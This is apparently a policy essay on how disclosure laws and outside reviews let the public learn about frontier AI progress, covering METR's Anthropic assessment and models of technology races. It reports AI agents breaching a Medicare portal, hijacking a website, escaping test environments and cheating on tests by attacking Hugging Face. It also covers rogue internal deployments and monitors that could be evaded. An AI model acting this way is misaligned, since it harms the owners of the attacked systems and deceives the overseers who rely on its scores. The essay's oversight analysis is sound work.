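Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it itself, which probably hastened OpenAI's disclosure. But when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

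SB 53 probably did not require a report on the Medicare breach either, for the reasons Arnold and Llerena give. Even if OpenAI had filed one with California, the warning might never have reached Australia, because state officials have express power to forward incident reports only within the state and to the US federal government.

In another case, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local reports that the public learned of this only months later, when Reuters connected the company to the incident.

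Other developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them. When KQED reported on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed a model escaping its test environment. Anthropic and Meta disclosed further breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers had disclosed no breakouts at that time, but that is not good evidence that their models stayed contained.

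Arnold and Llerena point out that under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose the most face the most scrutiny. That may be one reason OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, now wants California to make SB 53 stricter. A stricter law would put the same duty on its rivals.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside check of an AI developer's progress so far took place at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR assigned staff equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw forecasts for a future model, as well as internal data on computing power, staffing, training methods and the test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Its staff did not have unrestricted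 access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate concerns well-specified tasks, most of which have clear right answers, so it may not hold for messier work.

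METR based its main calculation on AECI, which combines many tests into one scale. AECI is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. A factor of 1.9 means Anthropic's models gained about as much on this scale in one year as they had previously gained in nearly two. The result depends on which models and methods are used.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
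|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across METR's alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Earlier estimate in an Anthropic system card, without the latest internal models | about 1.7 |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would presumably exaggerate the later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to standard tests less than its rivals do, which could make comparisons across companies misleading.

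Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see steady progress with one jump, at Claude Mythos. That reading no longer fits the data once internal models are included. Even Greenblatt, a well-informed outsider, had expected AI to speed up the year's progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because the companies had been saying for some time that progress was accelerating, but outsiders had no good way to check these claims.

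METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Readers cannot retrace much of this reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions and published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

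The redactions matter more because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. Another team with the same documents might have reached a different number. The public can examine the AECI figures but has to rely on METR's judgment for the strongest part of the case.

### A number just below two

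METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and could compare it with what the company had told the public. Anthropic had publicly described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

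METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Anthropic let METR see the private version and publish the criticism, though no law required it to.

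The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The announcement came in an amended S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. The threshold covers both observed and expected acceleration. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. If METR was right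 about July's models, the public learned of this nearly four months late.

Securities law may have required the announcement, though no AI law did. A company that offers shares must disclose facts that would matter to investors, and Anthropic may have judged this to be one. Investors can sue if such a filing is materially false. The Associated Press put the offering at about $81 billion in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so a false statement to investors could cost the company far more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. But securities law protects people who might lose money on the shares, so a danger to everyone else counts only if it also affects the company's prospects. A developer that stays private does not have to file an S-1.

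On 22 November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, and a lower loss generally means a more capable model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from this record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

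No AI law required OpenAI to publish the record, and by the time it did, the faster progress had been under way for most of a year. METR could analyse OpenAI's numbers, but outsiders cannot reproduce them because OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code.

### Reviewers work on the company's terms

METR's access to Anthropic has varied a good deal between reviews. It received unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). When METR (2026) checked Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

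In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

Even a limited review can find errors that readers of a summary would miss. Anthropic supported one claim in its February 2026 risk report with a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) found that the survey was small and badly framed, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative response. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed.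 An official in Sacramento who received only a few sentences saying that a staff survey had found little risk could not have caught these errors.

The later evidence existed partly because outsiders could use Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic in part because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in an important field. If only Anthropic's staff had been able to use the model, METR could not have concluded anything from the lack of such reports.

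METR has also examined several companies at once in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The report assesses the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate inside a company without its knowledge or permission. METR asked what harm the agents could do, why they might try, and whether the company's controls would leave them an opportunity. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning, according to METR's announcement as reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

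Each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public one. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. Redactions therefore weakened this report much less than they weakened METR's later work at Anthropic. METR published the results on 19 May, about two months after the period it studied. Results published that quickly can inform new rules, but they come far too late to warn anyone about a gap that lasts five weeks.

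Only those four companies took part in the pilot, all voluntarily. METR refuses payment for its risk assessments but accepts access and free use of models, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A company that dislikes a review can decline the next one. METR's criticism of two Anthropic reports suggests that it is still willing to criticize the developers it depends on for access, but a developer with more to hide would be less likely to grant that access.

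Models can also mislead their own developers. Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier METR report that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on METR's hardest tasks. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. A company could therefore honestly report a score that its model got by cheating. To catch this, a reviewer needs records of what the model did during the test as well as its score.

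### What the law does to keep companies truthful

SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements also covers what a large frontier developer says about following its own framework, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic's sentence about a factor of two would probably survive a challenge, since its private central estimate was below two. The ban is better suited to plain lies. If a company's tests showed a model escaping its controls in 30 of 100 trials and the company told the state that the model had never done so, the company would clearly be breaking the law, but the attorney general would have to obtain the test records to prove it.

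A rule on redactions should help preserve some of those records. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, lets developers redact the documents they must publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator in 2029 could still compare what a company published in 2026 with the unredacted version. But no official is required to make that comparison routinely. The rule also may not cover voluntary publications, such as an outside evaluator's report that the company has redacted.

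The state will usually need an employee to tell it that a comparison is worth making. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) says that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees the bill protects and weakened other safeguards. An engineer who trains models may know that progress is much faster than the company has admitted, but not be protected because the job does not concern risk. Even a protected employee may have no grounds for a report, since understating the rate of progress may not breach the act or pose a specific danger to the public.

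Independent audits would depend less on chance, but California and New York dropped them from their laws, and the first ones in Illinois are not due until 2028. California has since adopted laws setting standards for outside audits of AI, which the governor's office calls the first in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The standards should make it harder for a company to present a friendly reviewer's work as an audit.

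Who decides the scope of an audit matters as much as who carries it out. METR and Redwood had agreed not to investigate what OpenAI knew in May about the Hugging Face incident. Members of Congress have demanded key records of the incident from OpenAI, with little success. An auditor with a legal right to those records could have asked what the company knew. Mowshowitz also wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version of METR's assessment.

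## Could disclosure speed up races or help thieves?

Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment, saying the details could speed up other developers. The same worry applies to any duty to report on unreleased models. A company that learns it is just behind a rival may drop its precautions to catch up, and a thief may learn whose model is worth stealing. Mathematical models of technology races support the worry about rivals when the competitors are closely matched and even a small lead guarantees a win. When rivals are far apart, or luck helps to decide the winner, similar models favour disclosure.

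### A race in which ignorance is safest

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum called µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.

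A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill can add up to µ points to a team's score, and dropping all precautions adds one, so if µ is 2, skill can make up to twice as much difference as recklessness.

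Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They compared three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, e is 1, and µ is 2.

If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both take full precautions, so there is no risk of disaster. A team that cut its safety by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by 0.1/µ, or 0.05. But it already expects to win half the time, and the cut would make those wins 0.1 less likely to end well, which lowers its chance of a safe win by 0.05. The two effects cancel, so the team gains nothing by cutting safety.

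If each team knows only its own capability, its equilibrium safety is its capability divided by 1 + e(n − 1), where n is the number of teams. Here that is half its capability. The stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins, with a 25% chance of disaster. It doesn't cut safety further because it would already beat most of the rivals it might face.

Now suppose both teams can see both numbers. If the stronger team took full precautions, it would score 0.5, and the weaker team would lower its safety to just under 0.8 to beat that, because at e = 1 losing is worth nothing to it. The stronger team would then have to cut its own safety, and so on, until the stronger team's safety reached 0.2 and its score 1.3. The weaker team could match that score only by taking no precautions at all, so the stronger team still wins, but now with an 80% chance of disaster.

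In general, when the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the weaker team's capability is 0.3 instead of 1.3. The lead is then 1.2, so the leader can take full precautions and the risk falls to zero, compared with 25% if each team knew only its own capability. With these values of e and µ, disclosure makes the race safer whenever the weaker team is less than half as capable as the stronger. Half of all possible pairs meet this condition, but disclosure adds more risk in the closer races than it removes in the others, so the average risk rises from 33% to 42%.

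The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these average risks of disaster for other values:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

AI developers test their own models, so they cannot be totally ignorant, and a legislature is therefore choosing between the last two columns. Disclosure nearly triples the risk in a two-team race where skill matters a great deal, but makes almost no difference with five teams, which is closer to the number of developers near the frontier. Disclosure reduces the risk when enmity is lower and skill matters little.

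These results pose a problem for supporters of a balance of power, who want several developers to have comparable AI models. In this model of a race, the leader is least careful when the gap is small and known.

### When luck helps decide the winner

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relaxed that assumption for a race between two states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model, a state with score k₁ beats one with score k₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))), where e is now the usual mathematical constant. They call m the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20.

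This change can reverse the result. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that. States are most tempted to cut safety when they know they are almost level and the slightest lead will win. Once luck matters, cutting safety no longer makes victory nearly certain, so both states quickly restore their precautions. States that don't know each other's capabilities respond more slowly to the same change, because a small cut was always less likely to decide their race.

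Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built intercontinental missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only four, but it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Credible disclosure might have prevented much of this. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, was credible, and it pushed the United States to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not race to match them.

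A handful of cases can illustrate a model but not test it. The missile case is still relevant to AI. Khrushchev's boast was a kind of disclosure, and it did harm because it was false and the Americans could not check it. An AI company that exaggerates what its in-house models can do to impress investors could provoke rivals in the same way.

How dangerous disclosure is depends partly on how decisive the AI race is, which Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging by how fast and certain the participants expect progress to be. In 1939–40, when estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, physicists were still publishing important results on fission. They became more secretive as a bomb began to look achievable. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues could treat transformative AI as decades away, which implied low decisiveness and favoured openness. That view is much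 harder to maintain now that METR has found progress at Anthropic accelerating. If Kokotajlo is right that even a six-month lead would probably be too big, the leading companies are in the kind of race where knowing each other's exact positions does the most harm.

However, the danger also depends on how much a company loses by coming second. Buterin argued that the owner of the second-strongest AI could still defend itself, which corresponds to lower enmity in these models. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that lower enmity never makes the race less safe, whatever the teams know. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, has a similar result. The rival that is behind does not use a risky technology until it has caught up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or that the one behind is not very capable.

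People seem to behave much as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' attitudes to risk did not significantly predict their unsafe choices once the analysis controlled for their position in the race and earlier play. The study still recommends more transparency, to relieve the pressure to match a rival's unsafe behaviour. A company that learns its rival is slightly ahead has a reason to cut corners, but it has less reason if it can see the rival keeping its precautions. The race models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu cover only disclosure of capability. They leave out information about precautions, which may be safer for rivals to share.

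### What secrecy does between states

Secrecy can also cause conflict. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that states often fight because each has private information about its own strength. Suppose two states dispute something worth $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If both are sure they would win, each expects to gain $80 from war, and no division can give both that much. If they agree that their chances are even, each expects only $30 from war, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30.

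Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan would not dare to attack. The Russians had little reason to believe a mere announcement, so Japan could have changed their minds only by revealing how it planned to win, which would have made the plan less likely to work. A government that wanted to convince another of its AI's strength would also need to offer proof, and the proof might help the other side prepare.

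Information does not always prevent war, however. Fearon shows that if attacking first gives a large enough advantage, two states may be unable to keep the peace even when they know everything about each other. Suppose a state wins 65% of the wars it starts and 35% of those its rival starts, and that each side's losses from fighting equal a tenth of what is at stake. Striking first then raises a state's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, which outweighs the combined losses of 20 points, so under any peace agreement at least one side would gain by attacking. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, describes such failures of commitment as a greater danger than private information. If so, telling a hostile government that its rival is months away from a decisive AI system could provoke an attack.

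States also resist inspection because inspectors might learn more than whether the state is complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that monitoring must reveal enough to expose cheating but not enough to give the other side a military advantage, and that sometimes no level of monitoring does both. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspections after the Gulf War because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections, but not armies or air forces.

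AI is a hard case for this kind of deal. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe point out that when a technology is closely integrated with a country's economy and armed forces, proving compliance can expose other capabilities. An inspector with enough access to determine what an unreleased model can do might also see how the company trained it. The same model may both write the company's software and find flaws in other people's software.

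A domestic regulator is a much safer recipient because it does not compete with the company or plan to attack it. The problem returns if the regulator shares the information abroad, as the European Commission may do under confidentiality agreements. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, the two states can always reach a deal when monitoring exposes nothing except compliance, however tempting it is to cheat. That is a good reason to design reports that prove one thing and reveal little else, such as an audited figure for the share of computing power a company gives to autonomous research.

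Armed forces have a rule of thumb for what to reveal. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) advises a state to hide a capability if it is unique and the enemy could easily counter it, and says the state can reveal one that is not unique if the enemy would be slow to respond. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019) applies similar reasoning to long peacetime rivalries. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme to disrupt Soviet military command electronically. The United States kept the programme secret because the Soviet Union could easily have fixed the weaknesses it exploited.

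For the public, this advice is a reason to favor disclosure. A model that finds software flaws is the sort of capability that the other side can easily counter, by patching the flaws. A state or company that wants to use them therefore has a strong reason to hide the model, and everyone who runs the software has an equally strong reason to want to know about it.

Developers can also disclose what a technology does without disclosing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft worked, but fed it false information about how. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's work in *Article Review 145*, recommends showing what a weapon can do while withholding the technical data. AI companies can do this without the deception, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December 2026 when they announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography but withheld their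 methods.

### What a report could give away

Reports on in-house models could reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of a model's family, or of how a company divides its computing power, could let rivals learn well before any release that a new pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) had begun. Rivals could then start their own runs sooner. News that a company had moved much of its computing power to in-house research could have the same effect. A precise account of where AI agents help with training could also give competitors new ideas.

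Describing safeguards carries a different risk. If a company publishes how its monitors work and which attacks they failed to stop, an outsider can use that information to evade them. Charnock and colleagues note that a misaligned AI model can do the same. This hazard is particular to AI companies, since the system they are guarding may be able to read the report. Charnock and colleagues also ask how many employees can use an in-house model and how senior they are, and the answer could help a spy decide whom to bribe.

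But if companies keep their safeguards secret from everyone, outsiders can't help find the weaknesses. David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. American and British government testers received non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety filters and found techniques that would have defeated them, and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters. Thieves or misaligned models might have found the same weaknesses and not reported them.

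Disclosure could add to the risk that someone steals a model, and theft matters in a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that espionage brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. But a capable spy agency already knows which few companies have the best models, and it can read news reports and company announcements. Disclosing that an in-house model is much better at hacking may make it a somewhat more attractive target. A floor plan, a staff list or a description of the access controls would help a thief far more, and defenders elsewhere do not need them. Government offices that collect detailed reports from every leading developer would also become worthwhile targets, so they should not collect details they cannot protect.

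Disclosure can help rivals simply by showing them that a line of research works. OpenAI's October manuscripts showed competitors what a single prompt could achieve, even though OpenAI kept the model to itself. Safety warnings can have this effect too. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) presents a model in which a company that warns of a danger also reveals that it is ahead, and its rivals speed up. Companies might therefore keep quiet about the dangers that others most need to hear about.

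Some of this information spreads even without mandatory disclosure. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models in-house and only a fifth expected public release. But participants also mentioned insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Rivals may be at least as alarmed by rumours as by a report, and they may overestimate the company's lead, as the US Air Force overestimated its rival's.

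Another reason to withhold a model, one researcher told Field and colleagues, is that competitors can distil a public one by training a cheaper model on its answers. They can't distil a written report, so a report can tell outsiders what a model can do while exposing much less of the company's work than a release would.

Disclosure may also discourage companies from looking for problems. Charnock and colleagues worry that a company that must publish unflattering findings about its own governance will examine it less closely. California's law, which requires companies to summarize the assessments they have made, creates a weaker form of this incentive. Confidential disclosure reduces the embarrassment of a bad result, though a regulator may still object to it. Charnock and colleagues add that a company could point to a rival's weaker safeguards to argue that its own are good enough.

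### Summaries for the public, details for regulators

The usual answer to all these concerns is a two-version report, as Charnock and colleagues propose, with a summary for the public and the details for regulators and trusted evaluators. A company could tell regulators about a model's family first and publish it after a short delay, and could report its use of computing power as a share or an index instead of raw figures. The public version could describe how the company trains models to behave well, since this seldom reveals a specific weakness, but leave out exactly how its monitors work.

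This answer works well against theft and the copying of methods. A bank needs to know that a stronger model exists, but not its architecture, and a hospital does not need to know the settings of an AI company's monitors.

Disclosing the details only to a regulator works less well against races. Rival companies would still know only their own capabilities. In the two-team example, the risk then stays at 25% whether the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3 or 1.5 and 0.3. Full disclosure would raise it to 80% in the first case and cut it to zero in the second. A regulator with reports from both companies could tell the cases apart, and might try to announce the gap only when it was large. But companies would soon work out that silence meant their rival was close, and would have the same reason to cut corners as if the regulator had told them so.

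A regulator could avoid this by giving every company the same information on a fixed schedule, or by using what it knows to enforce safety standards on all of them. Enforcement would help most in a close race, because neither company would have to fear that the other was skimping on safety. But the regulator would need legal powers well beyond receiving reports, and California's emergency office does not have them.

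Delaying disclosure has a similar weakness. It protects a training method until rivals have found it themselves, but a warning loses its value at least as fast as the secret does. If a company is allowed to wait three months before telling the public about a stronger model, a gap as short as Astra's would close before outsiders learned of it.

A company that decides what to redact can easily conclude that an embarrassing fact is also a commercial secret. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment may have been entirely justified, but readers cannot tell. An official with access to the full text could rule on disputed redactions, though one more person would then see the secrets.

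Even officials can know too little if a secret is kept too closely. Green and Long describe American war games in which many participants lack clearance for the most secret weapons, and planners ask them to trust that the weapons exist and will work. One war-gamer called such weapons "magic pixie dust". Similarly, a hospital regulator who hears only that some company has a dangerous new model cannot plan properly for it.

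Dividing information this way hurts the public more than it hurts rival developers. Rivals hire one another's staff, hear rumours and understand hints in technical papers, so they can fill in much of what a vague summary leaves out, while a bank or hospital usually can't. The facts that most deserve prompt publication are therefore ones rivals have probably guessed already: that a company's staff are using a model clearly stronger than its public one, roughly when they began, and which kinds of danger have increased. Publishing these would still push some close rivals to hurry, but it would give them little they could copy.

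## Does disclosure give others what they need to restore a balance?

Disclosure can alert others that a stronger model exists, but under current laws the information goes mostly to government offices that must keep it secret. Disclosure does not improve anyone else's AI. A warning gives people more time only if it comes early, and it helps only those who can act on it. Anthropic's warning in April 2026, when it announced its Claude Mythos Preview model, helped mostly because it came with access to the model. The news that December that AI had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography was a useful warning because a remedy already existed.

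### One model, month by month

Suppose a large frontier developer trains a new model for three months, passing 10^25 operations on the third day and 10^26 after about a month. Staff start using the model in month 0, and the company releases it worldwide in month 6. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and some of its staff work in New York. New York's law is already in force, and no critical safety incident occurs.

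The European Commission hears first, through the company's notice that the model will pass 10^25 operations. The notice arrives around month −3, when training begins, or earlier if the company booked the chips well in advance. About five weeks later, the AI Office should have any update to the company's safety framework, including a forecast of when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier. The office then knows a large model is coming, but not how good it will be.

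The AI Office may learn a little more from the report on the company's previous model, which the company updates every six months. But the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lets the company skip an update if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, which is when an update would be most informative.

The company does not have to tell California or New York when the model passes 10^26 operations. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the state's new office to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, but that list does not include their models.

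No law requires the company to tell anyone in month 0 that staff have started using the model. On the default schedule, the first internal-use summary that could mention this reaches California and New York by month 3, if the company has assessed the risk. The summary may contain little more than a statement that the risk is low.

The public has to wait until month 6, when the company publishes its transparency report and a summary of its European Model Report. Rival developers get the same documents on the same day but will learn much more by using the model. Federal reviewers may see the model somewhat earlier under the White House's voluntary framework, on terms that few outsiders have read.

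| Audience | Model released in month 6 | Model never released |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Month 6: published reports, and the model itself | Nothing about this model |
| Rival developers | Month 6: the same as the public | Nothing about this model |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Month 3: first internal-use summary | Month 3, then every three months |
| New York's office | Month 3: the same, with power to forward it to other government bodies | Month 3, then every three months |
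| EU AI Office | Month −3: notice; about five weeks later: framework update; month 6: Model Report | Notice and framework update if the company planned a release; otherwise disputed |

The last column depends partly on when the company decides to keep the model for its own staff. If it decides in month 5, the Commission already has the notice and the forecast, but the company never has to write a Model Report. If it never meant to sell the model, its lawyers could argue that it did not have to send the Commission even the notice. In both cases, the two states keep receiving summaries for as long as the company assesses its internal use.

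### How much progress the delay hides

The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 3.5 points a quarter. If the company's in-house models improve at the same rate, its best one may already be 3.5 points ahead of the model an official reads about in a month 3 summary. When the public gets that model in month 6, the gap may be 7 points.

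METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before would double these figures:

| Delay before outsiders learn | Progress at 14 points a year | Progress at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Five weeks, as with OpenAI's Astra | 1.3 points | 2.7 points |
| Three months | 3.5 points | 7 points |
| Six months | 7 points | 14 points |
| One year | 14 points | 28 points |

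If the best models improve twice as fast, a six-month delay in disclosure hides as much progress as a one-year delay did before. Quarterly reports would have to come about every six weeks to be no more out of date than they were.

The gap can grow much larger if the company stops releasing models. Suppose its in-house models gain 28 points a year while the best models others sell gain 14. A lead of 7 points in month 0 becomes 21 after one year and 35 after two. In its regular summaries to two state offices, the company would report that it was still using its models and still considered the risk low, but it would not have to mention that its lead had grown fivefold.

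These calculations are only a rough guide, because an average over many tests can hide a jump in one dangerous skill. A model that gained 3.5 points overall might have become a little better at everything, or much better at hacking and no better at anything else, and the difference would matter a great deal to defenders.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a warning that came with access

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it restricted access to the model. Anthropic (2026) believed the model's abilities could reshape cybersecurity, so it created Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to secure important software. Anthropic described the aim as giving defenders "a head start". The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that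 build or maintain critical software.

The announcement gave every hospital and small software company a good reason to install updates faster, because finding bugs was about to get much easier. But it did not identify the weaknesses in their own software. Glasswing's partners could find theirs by running the model on their code. By early June, roughly 50 of them had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations, and it has since set up three tiers of access that security teams can apply for.

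A flaw stays dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the fix, so discovering 10,000 flaws is not the same as repairing them. Still, access to the model achieved something that a warning alone could not have.

Access also helped outsiders judge whether to believe the warning. At first they had little besides Anthropic's word. A commentator quoted by Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* thought the model sounded overhyped and complained that a company was praising its power while telling others "you can't evaluate it yourself." The British government's AI Security Institute, which got to test the model, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it was a step up from earlier models, with a significant improvement in simulated attacks that take many steps.

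Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear gain in finding them. This finding is much more useful to a defender than the phrase "reshape cybersecurity", because it suggests that attackers will exploit flaws sooner after they are found. Companies that install updates once a month would have to reconsider that schedule.

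California's law probably required part of this disclosure, because Anthropic deployed the model by giving it to partners for their own security work and so had to publish a transparency report. But the law did not require Anthropic to share the model with defenders or let a foreign government test it.

### The cryptography findings: a warning that came with a remedy

Anthropic had published cryptographic research openly before. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) described two attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use, so publishing the details put nobody at immediate risk.

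Later in the year, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

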